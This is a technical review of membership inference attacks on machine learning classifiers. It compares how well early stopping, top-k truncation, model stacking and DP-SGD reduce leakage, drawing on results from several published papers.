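# Early stopping, top-k truncation, model stacking and DP-SGD as defences against membership inference

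## What membership inference is and how a defence is scored

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. Usually the attacker already has the record, sends it to the trained model as any customer could, and infers from the output whether the model was trained on it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the attack to classifiers, which sort each input into one of several classes. Geneticists had met the problem earlier, when they learned that an outsider could use a study's published summary statistics to work out whether a given person's genome was in the study's data.

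Membership in a training set is sensitive when everyone in it shares something private, though for many datasets membership reveals little that is private. Suppose a hospital trains a model to choose medicine doses for people with one disease, using those patients' records. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned the neighbour's diagnosis. Developers also run membership inference attacks on their own models to measure how much the models leak, and researchers judge most defences by how much they reduce the attacks' success.

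### The game and the attacks

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, set the attack out as a game, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use nearly the same one:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads they pick a record at random from the training set (a member). On tails they draw a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
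3. The challenger gives the attacker the record together with its correct label.
4. The attacker queries the target model and guesses how the coin fell.

An attacker who guesses blindly is right half the time. Training records and other records come from the same population, so the attacker can't tell them apart from the record alone. Any accuracy above 50% must therefore come from what the attacker learns through the model.

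A classifier answers a query with a vector of class probabilities that add up to 1, called posteriors. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 for every record in the training set (the members), and the effect is usually weaker for other records (the non-members). In a made-up example, a three-class model might return 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for a member, and 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for a non-member of the same class. A membership inference attack is a rule for telling the vectors of members from those of non-members.

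The attacker cannot learn the rule from the target model, because they do not know which records are its members. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models to solve this problem. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains several models in the same way as the target, on the same commercial service if the target's owner used one. Because the attacker knows every member of these shadow models, they can query each one with its own training records and an equal number of other records, and label the resulting posteriors "in" or "out". They train a classifier to separate the two groups, then apply it to the target model's posteriors. Using 20 shadow models, the researchers attacked a classifier that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Of the records that the attack marked as members, 93.5% were members, and it missed fewer than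 1% of the members.

Much simpler rules can do nearly as well. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, tested four such rules on Purchase100, a set of shopping records grouped into 100 shopping styles. Half of the tested records were members.

| Rule | The attacker guesses "member" when | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the predicted class is the correct one | 59.5% |
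| Confidence | the probability of the correct class is above a threshold | 67.1% |
| Entropy | the entropy of the posteriors is below a threshold | 65.7% |
| Modified entropy | an entropy adjusted for the correct class is below a threshold | 67.1% |

The thresholds come from a shadow model and differ from class to class. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the probability is spread; it is 0.15 for the invented member above and 0.97 for the non-member. It ignores the correct label, so it is zero for a model that puts all its probability on one class, whether that class is right or wrong. Modified entropy uses the label. If p is the probability of the correct class and qᵢ are the probabilities of the others, it is −(1 − p) log p − Σ qᵢ log(1 − qᵢ), which is zero when the model is certain and right and infinite when it is certain and wrong. An earlier attack with a neural network got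 67.6% on the same target, so the attacker loses little by not using one.

All of these rules hold every record, or at least every record of one class, to the same standard. Yet some records are easy, and a model will be confident about them whether or not it trained on them. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues gives each record its own standard. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it, and notes how confident each is in the record's correct class. A rescaling, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), turns these confidences into numbers that roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, queries the target model, and computes

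Λ = (likelihood of the target's output under the "in" curve) / (likelihood under the "out" curve).

A large Λ is evidence of membership. A single confidence threshold treats two records alike if the target model gives them the same confidence, but Λ can differ between them. As an invented example, suppose that the model gives 95% to the correct class of two records, and that every curve has a standard deviation of 1 on the rescaled axis. The first record is unusual, with an "in" curve centred on 98% confidence and an "out" curve centred on 62%. Its Λ is about 13, which is good evidence of membership. The second record is easy, with curves centred on 99% and 98%. Its Λ is about 0.4, so the same 95% counts somewhat against membership.

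The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives a theoretical reason for using this ratio. It shows that no test with the same false-positive rate identifies more members than a threshold on the full likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that test, since it reduces the whole model to its confidence on one record. It also takes a lot of computation, as Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their experiments and found that the attack deteriorates quickly below 64. An offline variant needs less computation because it trains only "out" models, ahead of time, and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member.

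The computation LiRA requires matters when comparing attacks. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran LiRA with five shadow models against a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. LiRA guessed membership correctly 74% of the time, against 82% for the modified entropy rule. The small number of shadow models probably explains much of that reversal. LiRA's accuracy fell further, to 67%, when the attacker had to set the threshold from shadow models instead of from the true membership labels, which an auditor has but a real attacker does not.

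### Measures of success

Most attacks produce a score for each record, and the attacker labels every record scoring above a cut-off as a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members above the cut-off, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members above it. The common measures all derive from these two rates.

*Attack accuracy* is the share of correct guesses on an equal mix of members and non-members, so chance is 50%. *Advantage* is TPR minus FPR, which equals twice the attack accuracy, minus one. An attack accuracy of 60% is therefore an advantage of 20 percentage points. Yeom and colleagues define advantage this way, but *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) subtracts 50% from the accuracy instead, which gives half the figure. *Attack AUC* is the probability that a random member scores higher than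 a random non-member. It requires no cut-off, and chance is 0.5. *TPR at low FPR* is the share of members that the attacker identifies with a cut-off strict enough to misclassify very few non-members, for example 0.1%.

The last of these can give a very different result from the others. Two invented attacks, each on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, illustrate this. Attack A gives 100 members higher scores than all other records, which it scores at random. Attack B gives 100 non-members lower scores than all other records, which it also scores at random.

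| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Best attack accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Members identified at 0.1% FPR (one false accusation) | about 101 | about 1 |

Attack A shows with near certainty that a hundred people were in the training data. Attack B can show that a hundred people were not in it, but can't identify anyone who was.

Real attacks behave like this too. Carlini and colleagues attacked a model for CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, by applying a single threshold to its loss, which is low when confidence in the correct class is high. The attack accuracy was 60%. The 1% of records with the lowest loss should have been the most likely to be members, but only 48% of them were, while all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so this was a B-type attack. LiRA's attack accuracy was only a little higher, at 63.8%, but at 0.1% FPR it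 identified 8.4% of members, while the loss threshold identified none. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that a single threshold on CIFAR-10 had a higher AUC than an offline form of LiRA, 0.60 against 0.57, but identified only 0.1% of members at 0.1% FPR, against 4.5% for LiRA.

Even when the FPR is low, how far an accusation can be trusted depends on how rare members are. Suppose an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% is applied to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. It finds 100 members and wrongly accuses 99 other people, so about half of its accusations are correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 99% would be correct. Jebreel and Sánchez measured this effect for LiRA on CIFAR-10 models trained with several remedies against overfitting. The share of correct accusations averaged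 91% when one record in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was.

The low-FPR measure is not right for every purpose either. Chen and colleagues point out that a copyright holder screening a model for their own works would rather accept false alarms than miss a copy. For privacy, it is the best of the four measures, but it covers the whole population and can hide how exposed the most vulnerable record is.

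### Why overfitting leaks

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same population. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. This gap determines the accuracy of an attacker who uses the correctness rule, guessing "member" whenever the model is right. Suppose a model has 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy. The model is right on every member, so the attacker labels them all correctly. The model is also right on 80% of non-members, so the attacker mislabels those and labels the other 20% correctly. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack accuracy is (100% + 20%) / 2 = 60%.

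In general, this attack's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between training and test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues proved the equivalent statement that the attack's advantage equals the gap, which is 20 points here. The formula works well in practice. Song and Mittal's Purchase100 classifier had a training accuracy of 99.8% and a test accuracy of 80.9%, which predicts an attack accuracy of 59.45%. They measured 59.5%.

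The gap between training and test accuracy is better read as a lower bound on the advantage an attacker can get. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with 100% training and 83% test accuracy, Song and Mittal's attacks were 58.5% accurate using correctness and 73.7% accurate using confidence, which is nearly three times the advantage. Li and colleagues found a smaller difference. In all but one of their settings, the best existing attack had less than 1.5 times the advantage of the correctness rule, and they concluded that better attacks gain little more. Accuracy depends only on whether the top class is right, but the posteriors also show how confident the model is, and confidence can differ far more between training and test records. One CIFAR-10 model of Jebreel and Sánchez had an accuracy gap of only six points, but its average loss was 71 times as high on test records as on training records.

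Yeom and colleagues proved that a gap between a model's performance on training and test data is sufficient but not necessary for membership leakage. Carlini and colleagues found that attacks could identify a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap.

### Four defences and two readings

Early stopping ends training before the model has fully fitted its training data. Top-k truncation limits the model's output to the k largest posteriors or, in the strictest form, to the predicted label alone. In model stacking, the developer trains several models on separate data and feeds their outputs into another model, which gives the final answer. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient, the signal by which that example adjusts the model during training, and adds random noise, which makes it possible to prove a guarantee called differential privacy. *Evaluations of Machine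 Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) distinguishes such provable defences from empirical ones, which are supported only by having withstood the attacks tried against them.

Scoring a defence requires measuring both the success of the attack and the utility of the defended model, which here mostly means its test accuracy. Shokri and colleagues tried a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, on a model trained on Texas hospital records. Without the penalty, test accuracy was 55% and attack accuracy was 83%. A moderate penalty lowered attack accuracy to 66% without reducing test accuracy, which was 56%. A penalty five times as large lowered attack accuracy to 52%, almost chance, but test accuracy fell to 35%.

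The first reading also depends on the strength of the attack. MemGuard adds noise to the posteriors without changing the predicted label, and the reported attack accuracy against it was 50.1% on a set of location records. Song and Mittal repeated the test with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and trains the shadow models with it, and reached 69.1%. The defended model still had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 60.7%, and the correctness rule, which needs no posteriors, reached 68.7%.

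## The four defences side by side on a semi-supervised image classifier

*Semi-Leak* (He, Liu et al., 2022) tested all four defences on one CIFAR-100 classifier trained mostly on unlabelled images. Early stopping gave the best trade-off, removing about half of the attack's advantage over chance while lowering test accuracy by four points. Releasing only the largest posterior and averaging several models both had almost no effect. DP-SGD reduced the attack AUC the most, but the model could barely classify. The DP-SGD settings suggest a failed training run, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a privacy guarantee takes away.

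### Learning from unlabelled images

Semi-supervised learning uses a small set of labelled records together with a much larger set without labels. It suits tasks where data are plentiful and labelling is expensive. He and colleagues attacked models trained by three such methods, and tested the defences on the one that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FixMatch*. FixMatch trains on labelled images in the usual way. With an unlabelled image, a training step goes like this:

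1. The training program makes two altered copies of the image, a weak one (flipped or slightly shifted) and a strong one (heavily distorted).
2. The model classifies the weak copy. If the largest posterior is at least 0.95, the program adopts the predicted class as the image's pseudo-label, whether or not it is correct. Otherwise it ignores the image in this step.
3. The program adjusts the model so that the strong copy gets the same class with more confidence.

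Let c be the most probable class for the weak copy, and let p_w(c) and p_s(c) be the probabilities the model assigns to c for the weak and strong copies. An unlabelled image adds −log p_s(c) to the training loss if p_w(c) ≥ 0.95, and nothing otherwise. Few predictions reach this threshold at first, so the model learns mainly from the labelled images. As its confidence grows, more unlabelled images contribute to the loss.

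The target model was a WRN28-2, a 28-layer image network with about 1.5 million parameters. He and colleagues split the dataset into four equal parts to give the target and the shadow model separate sets of members and non-members. The target therefore had 15,000 members, 4,000 labelled and 11,000 unlabelled. Each of the 102,400 training steps used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, so each unlabelled image was used at least 3,000 times on average.

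### An attack on the model's consistency

FixMatch trains the model to make the same prediction for different augmented copies of a member. A good classifier will often do this for non-members too, although FixMatch doesn't train it to. The attack by He et al. is based on this difference.

The attacker makes ten weakly augmented and ten strongly augmented copies of the image and sends all twenty to the target model. They then measure the Jensen–Shannon distance between the resulting posteriors, which is zero when two posteriors are identical. Comparing weak copies with weak, strong with strong, and weak with strong gives three grids of 100 distances each. The attacker sorts each grid, joins the three into a list of 300 numbers, and passes the list to a small neural network, which they have trained on lists from a shadow model to distinguish members from non-members.

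On a CIFAR-10 model trained with 500 labels, this attack had an AUC of 0.780, against 0.722 for the best of the older attacks that He and colleagues tried. With 100 copies of each kind instead of ten, the AUC rose to 0.806. The attacker also doesn't need to know the target in detail. On a CIFAR-100 model with 500 labels, the AUC was 0.880 when the shadow model had the same architecture as the target and between 0.835 and 0.875 when it had a different one. With only weak copies, the AUC was still 0.876.

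### Leakage without a generalisation gap

These models leak membership information even though they hardly overfit in the usual sense. He et al. tracked several CIFAR-100 models with 500 labels through training and found that the attack AUC kept climbing while the generalisation gap stayed close to zero. The correctness rule depends on that gap, so it was useless. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with FlexMatch, a close relative of FixMatch, its AUC was 0.497, compared with 0.726 for the entropy rule, which uses only how spread out the posteriors are.

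For an unlabelled image, the model trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label, instead of the true label. Repeated training makes the model more confident in that prediction, whether or not it is correct. The model is therefore about as accurate on unlabelled members as on new images, but more confident on the members. He et al. measured the distance between the entropy distributions of members and non-members, and found that it grew during training along with the attack's success.

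In one of their results, on a FlexMatch model for CIFAR-100 with 500 labels, the confidence rule had an AUC of 0.955 for labelled members but only 0.370 for unlabelled ones, well below chance. When a pseudo-label is wrong, training lowers the probability of the true class, so the member gets a lower membership score than an image the model has never seen. Wrong pseudo-labels were probably common, since a FixMatch model trained on the same number of labels classified only 27.6% of test images correctly. The entropy rule, which does not use the true label, had an AUC of 0.894 on the same unlabelled members.

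With so few labels, the gap could hardly have been large. The 500 labelled images were one in thirty of the members, so memorising all of them would have raised training accuracy by only about 2.4 points. The model in the defence test had 4,000 labels, so its gap could have been larger. If it had classified all of those images correctly and 53% of the rest, the gap would have been about 12.5 points. He et al. nevertheless report almost no overfitting with 4,000 labels too.

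### What each defence achieved

The attack had an AUC of 0.918 on the undefended model, which is 0.418 above chance. The last column gives the share of this excess that each defence removed.

| Defence | Setting | Test accuracy | Change in points | Attack AUC | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.0% | | 0.918 | |
| Early stopping | stop after 70% of the steps | 49.0% | −4.0 | 0.695 | 53% |
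| Top-k truncation | k = 1 | 53.0% | 0 | 0.906 | 3% |
| "Stacking" | average of four networks | 54.9% | +1.9 | 0.905 | 3% |
| DP-SGD | clipping norm 1, noise multiplier 0.00001 | 3.4% | −49.6 | 0.598 | 77% |

The two 3% figures may not reflect a real effect. He et al. report the AUC of what appears to be the same 500-label model twice, once as 0.874 and once as 0.880, so repeated measurements can differ by at least 0.006. Truncation and averaging lowered the AUC by only about twice that.

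It isn't surprising that truncation did so little, because a confident model puts nearly all of the probability on one class. An attacker who sees that one number for twenty copies of an image has lost little information. He and colleagues do not specify whether their attacker still saw the number or only the class, which can also leak membership. A result in *Data Privacy Examination against Semi-Supervised Learning* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the difference could matter. Against a FixMatch model for CIFAR-100, the paper's own attack, which uses the posteriors, guessed membership correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 62.3% for an existing label-only attack. But that label-only attack checks whether the model classifies altered copies correctly, and correctness is a poor clue for images whose true labels the model never saw. A label-only attack that looked for agreement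 among the copies might do better.

The "stacking" row tests simple averaging, not model stacking in the usual sense. He and colleagues trained four networks on the same 15,000 images, rather than on separate data, and averaged their posteriors. Because every network had trained on every member, averaging them does not hide the members. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu, 2021) found that when such averaging improves accuracy, it generally makes members easier to identify.

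The accuracy gain in that row is also hard to interpret, because the four networks differed in width and two of them were wider than the target. In a separate experiment with 500 labels, He and colleagues found that increasing width alone raised both accuracy and leakage. From the narrowest network to the widest, test accuracy rose from 21.7% to 30.5% and attack AUC from 0.726 to 0.927. Some of the 1.9-point gain therefore probably came from the wider networks rather than from averaging.

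### Why stopping at 70% helped

He and colleagues noticed that the attack's AUC rose sharply late in training, so they tried early stopping. The defended model, stopped after 71,680 of the 102,400 steps, already had 49.0% test accuracy. The remaining steps added four percentage points of accuracy and 0.223 to the attack's AUC, more than half of the leakage in the finished model.

The confidence threshold probably accounts for part of this, since unlabelled images count only once the model is sure of them. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model, may also matter. He and colleagues started it at 0.03 and lowered it along a cosine curve, 0.03 × cos(πk/2N) at step k of N. It was still at 45% of its starting value 70% of the way through training, then fell to zero. Smaller steps may let a network fit details of individual training images that larger steps would keep disrupting.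 The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

Another experiment supports the idea that repeated exposure to the unlabelled images makes the model vulnerable to membership inference. He and colleagues varied the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each training step, again using FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 500 labels.

| Unlabelled per labelled image | Test accuracy | AUC, all members | AUC, labelled members | AUC, unlabelled members |
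|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 0.578 | 0.965 | 0.565 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.646 | 0.942 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 27.3% | 0.785 | 0.946 | 0.779 |
| 7 (the default) | 27.6% | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 24.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Going from seven to two removed 61% of the AUC above chance and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. By these figures it offered a better trade-off than early stopping, though this model was much weaker to begin with, so the loss of accuracy mattered more.

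The same table shows that an average AUC can mislead. With one unlabelled image per labelled one, the attack separated the labelled members from non-members almost perfectly, yet the overall AUC was only 0.578 because just 500 of the 15,000 members were labelled. He and colleagues give only the overall AUC for the defended models, so the 0.695 after early stopping could hide a similar split. Labelled images made up 27% of that model's members. If their AUC were still 0.95 and that of the unlabelled images were 0.60, the overall figure would be about 0.69. These two AUCs are invented, but a split like this is plausible because the model learns from its labelled images from the first step.

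There are other reasons to be cautious about early stopping's win. The test used one dataset, one attack and one setting per defence. He and colleagues plotted accuracy and attack AUC throughout training, so they could have chosen a favourable stopping point, but they report no comparable search for DP-SGD. They do not specify whether the attacker trained the shadow model with the same defence as the target, as an adaptive attacker would. They also report no TPR at low FPR, so their results don't rule out an attacker identifying some of the early-stopped model's training examples with near certainty.

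Lou and colleagues provide a partial check with a different attack. For each image, they measure how closely the model's posteriors on six altered copies agree with their average, and how close each set of posteriors is to complete certainty. A classifier trained on a shadow model then combines both measurements. All of their target models had generalisation gaps below eight points, partly because they already used some early stopping, but the attack was still more than 80% accurate against every one.

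They also trained their targets for different lengths of time, to reach four levels of test accuracy about four points apart. For FixMatch on CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 90.2% at the highest level and fell to 86.3%, 85.7% and 83.0% at the lower ones. Shorter training did help, but it reduced attack accuracy much less per point of test accuracy lost than He and colleagues found. Losing the first four points of test accuracy reduced attack accuracy above chance by about 10%, and losing all twelve reduced it by 18%. The two experiments used different measures, networks and amounts of data, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 53% in *Semi-Leak* looks more like a favourable case than a typical one.

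### What went wrong with DP-SGD

The DP-SGD model was right 3.4% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes. He and colleagues call DP-SGD the most effective defence but its loss of utility unacceptable, and they cite earlier work showing that a good privacy guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. But this model had no meaningful guarantee, because its training added almost no noise.

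DP-SGD adds noise separately to each of the network's 1.5 million parameters, here with a standard deviation of 0.00001, so the noise added in one step has a total length of about 0.00001 × √1,500,000, or 0.012. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a length of 1. The noise was about 1% of the most that one image could contribute, and it is very unlikely to have ruined the training.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026) found a similar result in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a noise multiplier of 0.29, which is 29,000 times as large as the one above. The network reached 43.4% test accuracy after 25 passes through the data, compared with 82.2% without clipping or noise. The privacy budget ε, where smaller values mean stronger privacy, was still at least 219, far too large for a useful guarantee.

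Carefully tuned DP-SGD achieves much higher accuracy with far stronger privacy. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. A comparison in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists their accuracy at ε = 1 as 56.4%. A semi-supervised CIFAR-100 model would do worse, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and De and colleagues had labels for every image, but these differences are far from enough to explain an accuracy of 3.4%.

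He and colleagues do not isolate the cause of the collapse, but there are at least three possible causes. The first is a change to the network. They used Opacus (Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues, 2021), a software library for DP-SGD. It does not allow batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch, because each example's gradient then depends on the others. Wide networks of this family normally contain such layers, so He and colleagues probably had to replace them. De and colleagues trained similar networks successfully with group normalisation, which avoids the problem, but they combined it with several other adjustments, including batches of 4,096 images and averaging the parameters over training.

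Clipping is another possible cause. It shortens every gradient with a norm above 1, so a learning rate chosen for ordinary training may be badly wrong. FixMatch itself could also have contributed, since it can fail without any privacy mechanism. When Sohn and colleagues trained it on weakly augmented copies instead of strongly augmented ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. The model trains on wrong pseudo-labels if it becomes confident in them, and it learns nothing from unlabelled images if its confidence never reaches the threshold. Two runs that He and colleagues do not report, one with the altered network alone and one with clipping but no noise, would have helped to tell these causes apart.

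The low attack AUC does not show that DP-SGD protected anyone either. A useless model that gave every image the same posteriors would reduce the attack's AUC to exactly 0.5. The DP-SGD model was nearly as useless, and the attack still had an AUC of 0.598.

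## The same defences on shopping, hospital and image records

*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) tests early stopping, model stacking and DP-SGD in ordinary supervised training, where every training record has its true label. This setting is a fairer test of DP-SGD. The paper also measures how much the undefended models leak through their predicted labels alone. Early stopping again gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than model stacking. Models trained properly with DP-SGD this time but lost a lot of accuracy, although on hospital records DP-SGD did about as well as very early stopping.

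Tang and colleagues made these comparisons to argue for their own defence, SELENA. It trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, leaving each record out of the training data for ten of the models. It then trains a final model to reproduce, for each record, the average answer of the ten models that were not trained on it.

### The data, the models and the attacker

Two of the three datasets, Purchase100 and Texas100, are versions of shopping and hospital data that Shokri and colleagues prepared. Purchase100 has 197,324 records, each showing which of 600 products a customer bought, and the model must assign the customer to one of 100 shopping styles. Texas100 has 67,330 records of hospital stays. Each has 6,170 yes-or-no entries covering diagnoses, causes of injury, procedures and personal details such as age and race, and the model must predict which of the 100 most common procedures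 was the main one. The third dataset is CIFAR-100.

Tang and colleagues used the data split from *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), with 20,000 shopping records (Purchase100), 10,000 hospital records (Texas100) and 50,000 images (CIFAR-100) for training. The target models were a four-layer network for Purchase100 and Texas100 and ResNet-18, a standard image network, for CIFAR-100. Unlike the semi-supervised models of He and colleagues, all three overfitted heavily, with generalisation gaps of 17 points on Purchase100, 27 on Texas100 and 23 on CIFAR-100.

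The attacker knows half of the training set and half of the test set, and has to sort the remaining records into members and non-members. This assumption favours the attacker, since someone curious about one patient is unlikely to have a list of 5,000 others. The attacker doesn't need shadow models, because they can set their thresholds using the target model's own responses to records whose membership they know. The thresholds therefore suit whatever defence is in place, which makes this a careful test.

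For each model, Tang and colleagues report the most accurate of several attacks that query the record once. The attacks were a neural network and the four threshold rules that Song and Mittal had tested.

### The results

Each cell gives test accuracy followed by attack accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 / 67.3 | 52.3 / 66.0 | 77.0 / 74.8 |
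| Predicted label only | 83.2 / 65.8 | 52.3 / 64.7 | 77.0 / 69.9 |
| Early stopping, at SELENA's accuracy | ≈79.3 / 58.1 | ≈52.6 / 66.0 | ≈74.6 / 63.6 |
| Early stopping, at SELENA's leakage | ≈71.3 / ≈54.3 | ≈39.2 / ≈55.1 | ≈63.6 / ≈58.3 |
| Model stacking | 73.6 / 62.4 | 46.3 / 63.8 | 66.5 / 63.2 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 56.0 / 52.8 | 39.1 / 53.8 | not tested |
| SELENA | 79.3 / 54.3 | 52.6 / 55.1 | 74.6 / 58.3 |

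The early-stopping figures are approximate. Tang and colleagues compared SELENA with the undefended model at two moments in that model's training, when their test accuracy was about the same and when they leaked about equally. For the second moment, they report only that early stopping was 8.0, 13.4 and 11.0 points less accurate than SELENA, so the accuracies in the table are SELENA's minus those gaps. That moment came very early in training, when a model's accuracy changes quickly from one pass through the data to the next.

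The attacks also differ between rows. Early stopping, stacking and DP-SGD were tested only against single-query attacks. The second row comes from label-only attacks on the undefended model. SELENA was tested against both kinds, as well as attacks designed against it. It has the best figures, though Aerni and colleagues later found that it leaves near-duplicate records especially exposed.

Small differences in the table mean little. Tang and colleagues warn in the *Artifact Appendix* to their code that rerunning their main experiments can change the results by up to about two points.

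### Early stopping against stacking

In the stacked model, a neural network and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) fed their outputs into a logistic regression, which gave the final answer. Each of the three was trained on separate data. On Purchase100, stacking lowered test accuracy by 9.6 points and removed 28% of the attack accuracy above chance, while early stopping lowered test accuracy by 3.9 points and removed 53%. On CIFAR-100, the stacked and early-stopped models leaked about the same amount of membership information, but the early-stopped model was eight points more accurate.

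The first early-stopping figure for Texas100 is not a real test of the defence. SELENA was slightly more accurate than the fully trained undefended model, so matching SELENA's accuracy meant hardly stopping early. The second figure comes from a model that had barely begun to learn. Neither model's accuracy is close to the stacked model's 46.3%.

An experiment by Song and Mittal provides a result between them. They used a very similar network, which also had 52.3% test accuracy on Texas100 when fully trained. Stopping training early, at 47.9% test accuracy, reduced attack accuracy from 67.8% to 59.5%. Stacking had lower test accuracy (46.3%) and higher attack accuracy (63.8%) than early stopping. Early stopping is therefore probably better on Texas100 too, although this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison because the two teams' attackers had different knowledge.

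Stacking loses accuracy at least partly because each component learns from only some of the data. Tang and colleagues also tried averaging all 25 of SELENA's preliminary models, each of which had seen about 60% of the training set. On Purchase100, the average leaked about as much as stacking, with 62.0% attack accuracy, but its test accuracy of 83.4% was almost ten points higher than stacking's. On CIFAR-100, it reached 78.1% test accuracy and 69.2% attack accuracy, both better than the undefended model. On Texas100, it raised test accuracy to 56.6% but gave no protection, with 67.7% attack accuracy.

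He and colleagues found almost no benefit from averaging four networks, but all four had trained on every member. Here, each member was missing from the training data of ten of the 25 models, which probably explains why averaging hid members somewhat better on two of the datasets.

### The price of stopping early

In *Semi-Leak*, early stopping lowered accuracy by four points and removed 53% of the attack's AUC above chance, whereas the experiments of Lou and colleagues suggested a much worse trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The supervised early-stopping results are closer to those in *Semi-Leak*, which is some evidence that its result was not a fluke.

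| Experiment | Test accuracy lost, in points | Share of attack accuracy above chance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, Tang and colleagues | 3.9 | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, Tang and colleagues | 2.4 | 45% |
| Purchase100, Song and Mittal | 4.5 | 46% |
| Texas100, Song and Mittal | 4.4 | 47% |

Early stopping can remove about half of the measured leakage from these models with little loss of accuracy, but removing most of it lowers accuracy much more. On Purchase100, increasing the share of leakage removed from 53% to 75% lowered accuracy by another eight points. On CIFAR-100, increasing it from 45% to 67% lowered accuracy by another eleven.

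Because early stopping is so simple, Song and Mittal proposed it as the baseline for any defence that gives up accuracy. They compared it with adversarial regularisation, which trains a classifier against a simulated attacker. Nasr and colleagues, who introduced that defence, had reported an attack accuracy of only 51.6% on Purchase100. Song and Mittal's threshold rules reached 59.5% against a defended model with 76.6% test accuracy. They reached 59.2% against an undefended model stopped early at 76.4% test accuracy, so adversarial regularisation gave no more protection than early stopping.

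Tang and colleagues found much the same. On Purchase100, adversarial regularisation had 78.5% test accuracy and 57.4% attack accuracy, barely different from early stopping at 79.3% and 58.1%.

### DP-SGD at a real privacy budget

Tang and colleagues fixed the privacy budget at ε = 4, tried noise multipliers from 1 to 3 on Purchase100 and from 1 to 2 on Texas100, and kept the most accurate model for each dataset. These models reached 56.0% accuracy on Purchase100 and 39.1% on Texas100, which both have 100 classes, even though the smallest multiplier tried was 100,000 times the one in *Semi-Leak*. This is further evidence that something other than noise ruined the *Semi-Leak* model.

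On Purchase100, DP-SGD still gave a poor trade-off between model accuracy and protection against the attacks tested. It lowered model accuracy by 27 points and brought attack accuracy down to 52.8%. Very early stopping kept about 15 points more model accuracy than DP-SGD, with attack accuracy only about 1.5 points higher.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) later found almost the same loss of accuracy on the same dataset, though the two undefended models differed. Their Purchase100 classifier reached 61.2% test accuracy with DP-SGD at ε = 2.38 and 87.5% without it, a loss of 26 points. DP-SGD may not be limited to these figures, because Tang and colleagues used a standard implementation and better tuning has since raised accuracy considerably on other data.

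On Texas100, by contrast, DP-SGD and very early stopping had nearly the same test accuracy (39.1% and about 39.2%) and similar attack accuracies (53.8% and about 55.1%). Both differences are within the variation that Tang and colleagues expect between runs. Only DP-SGD comes with a mathematical guarantee, so a developer who wanted this much protection and could accept losing 13 points of accuracy would have good reason to choose it.

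However, the tie holds only at that level of protection. A developer who accepts an attack accuracy near 60% could stop training later and keep about 48% test accuracy, judging by Song and Mittal's model. Tang and colleagues tested DP-SGD at only one value of ε, so they do not show whether a weaker guarantee would have kept as much accuracy. Training with DP-SGD also takes longer. In Khalil and colleagues' Purchase100 experiment, it took 3,507 seconds, compared with 1,201 for the undefended model and 200 for early stopping.

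### What the label alone gives away

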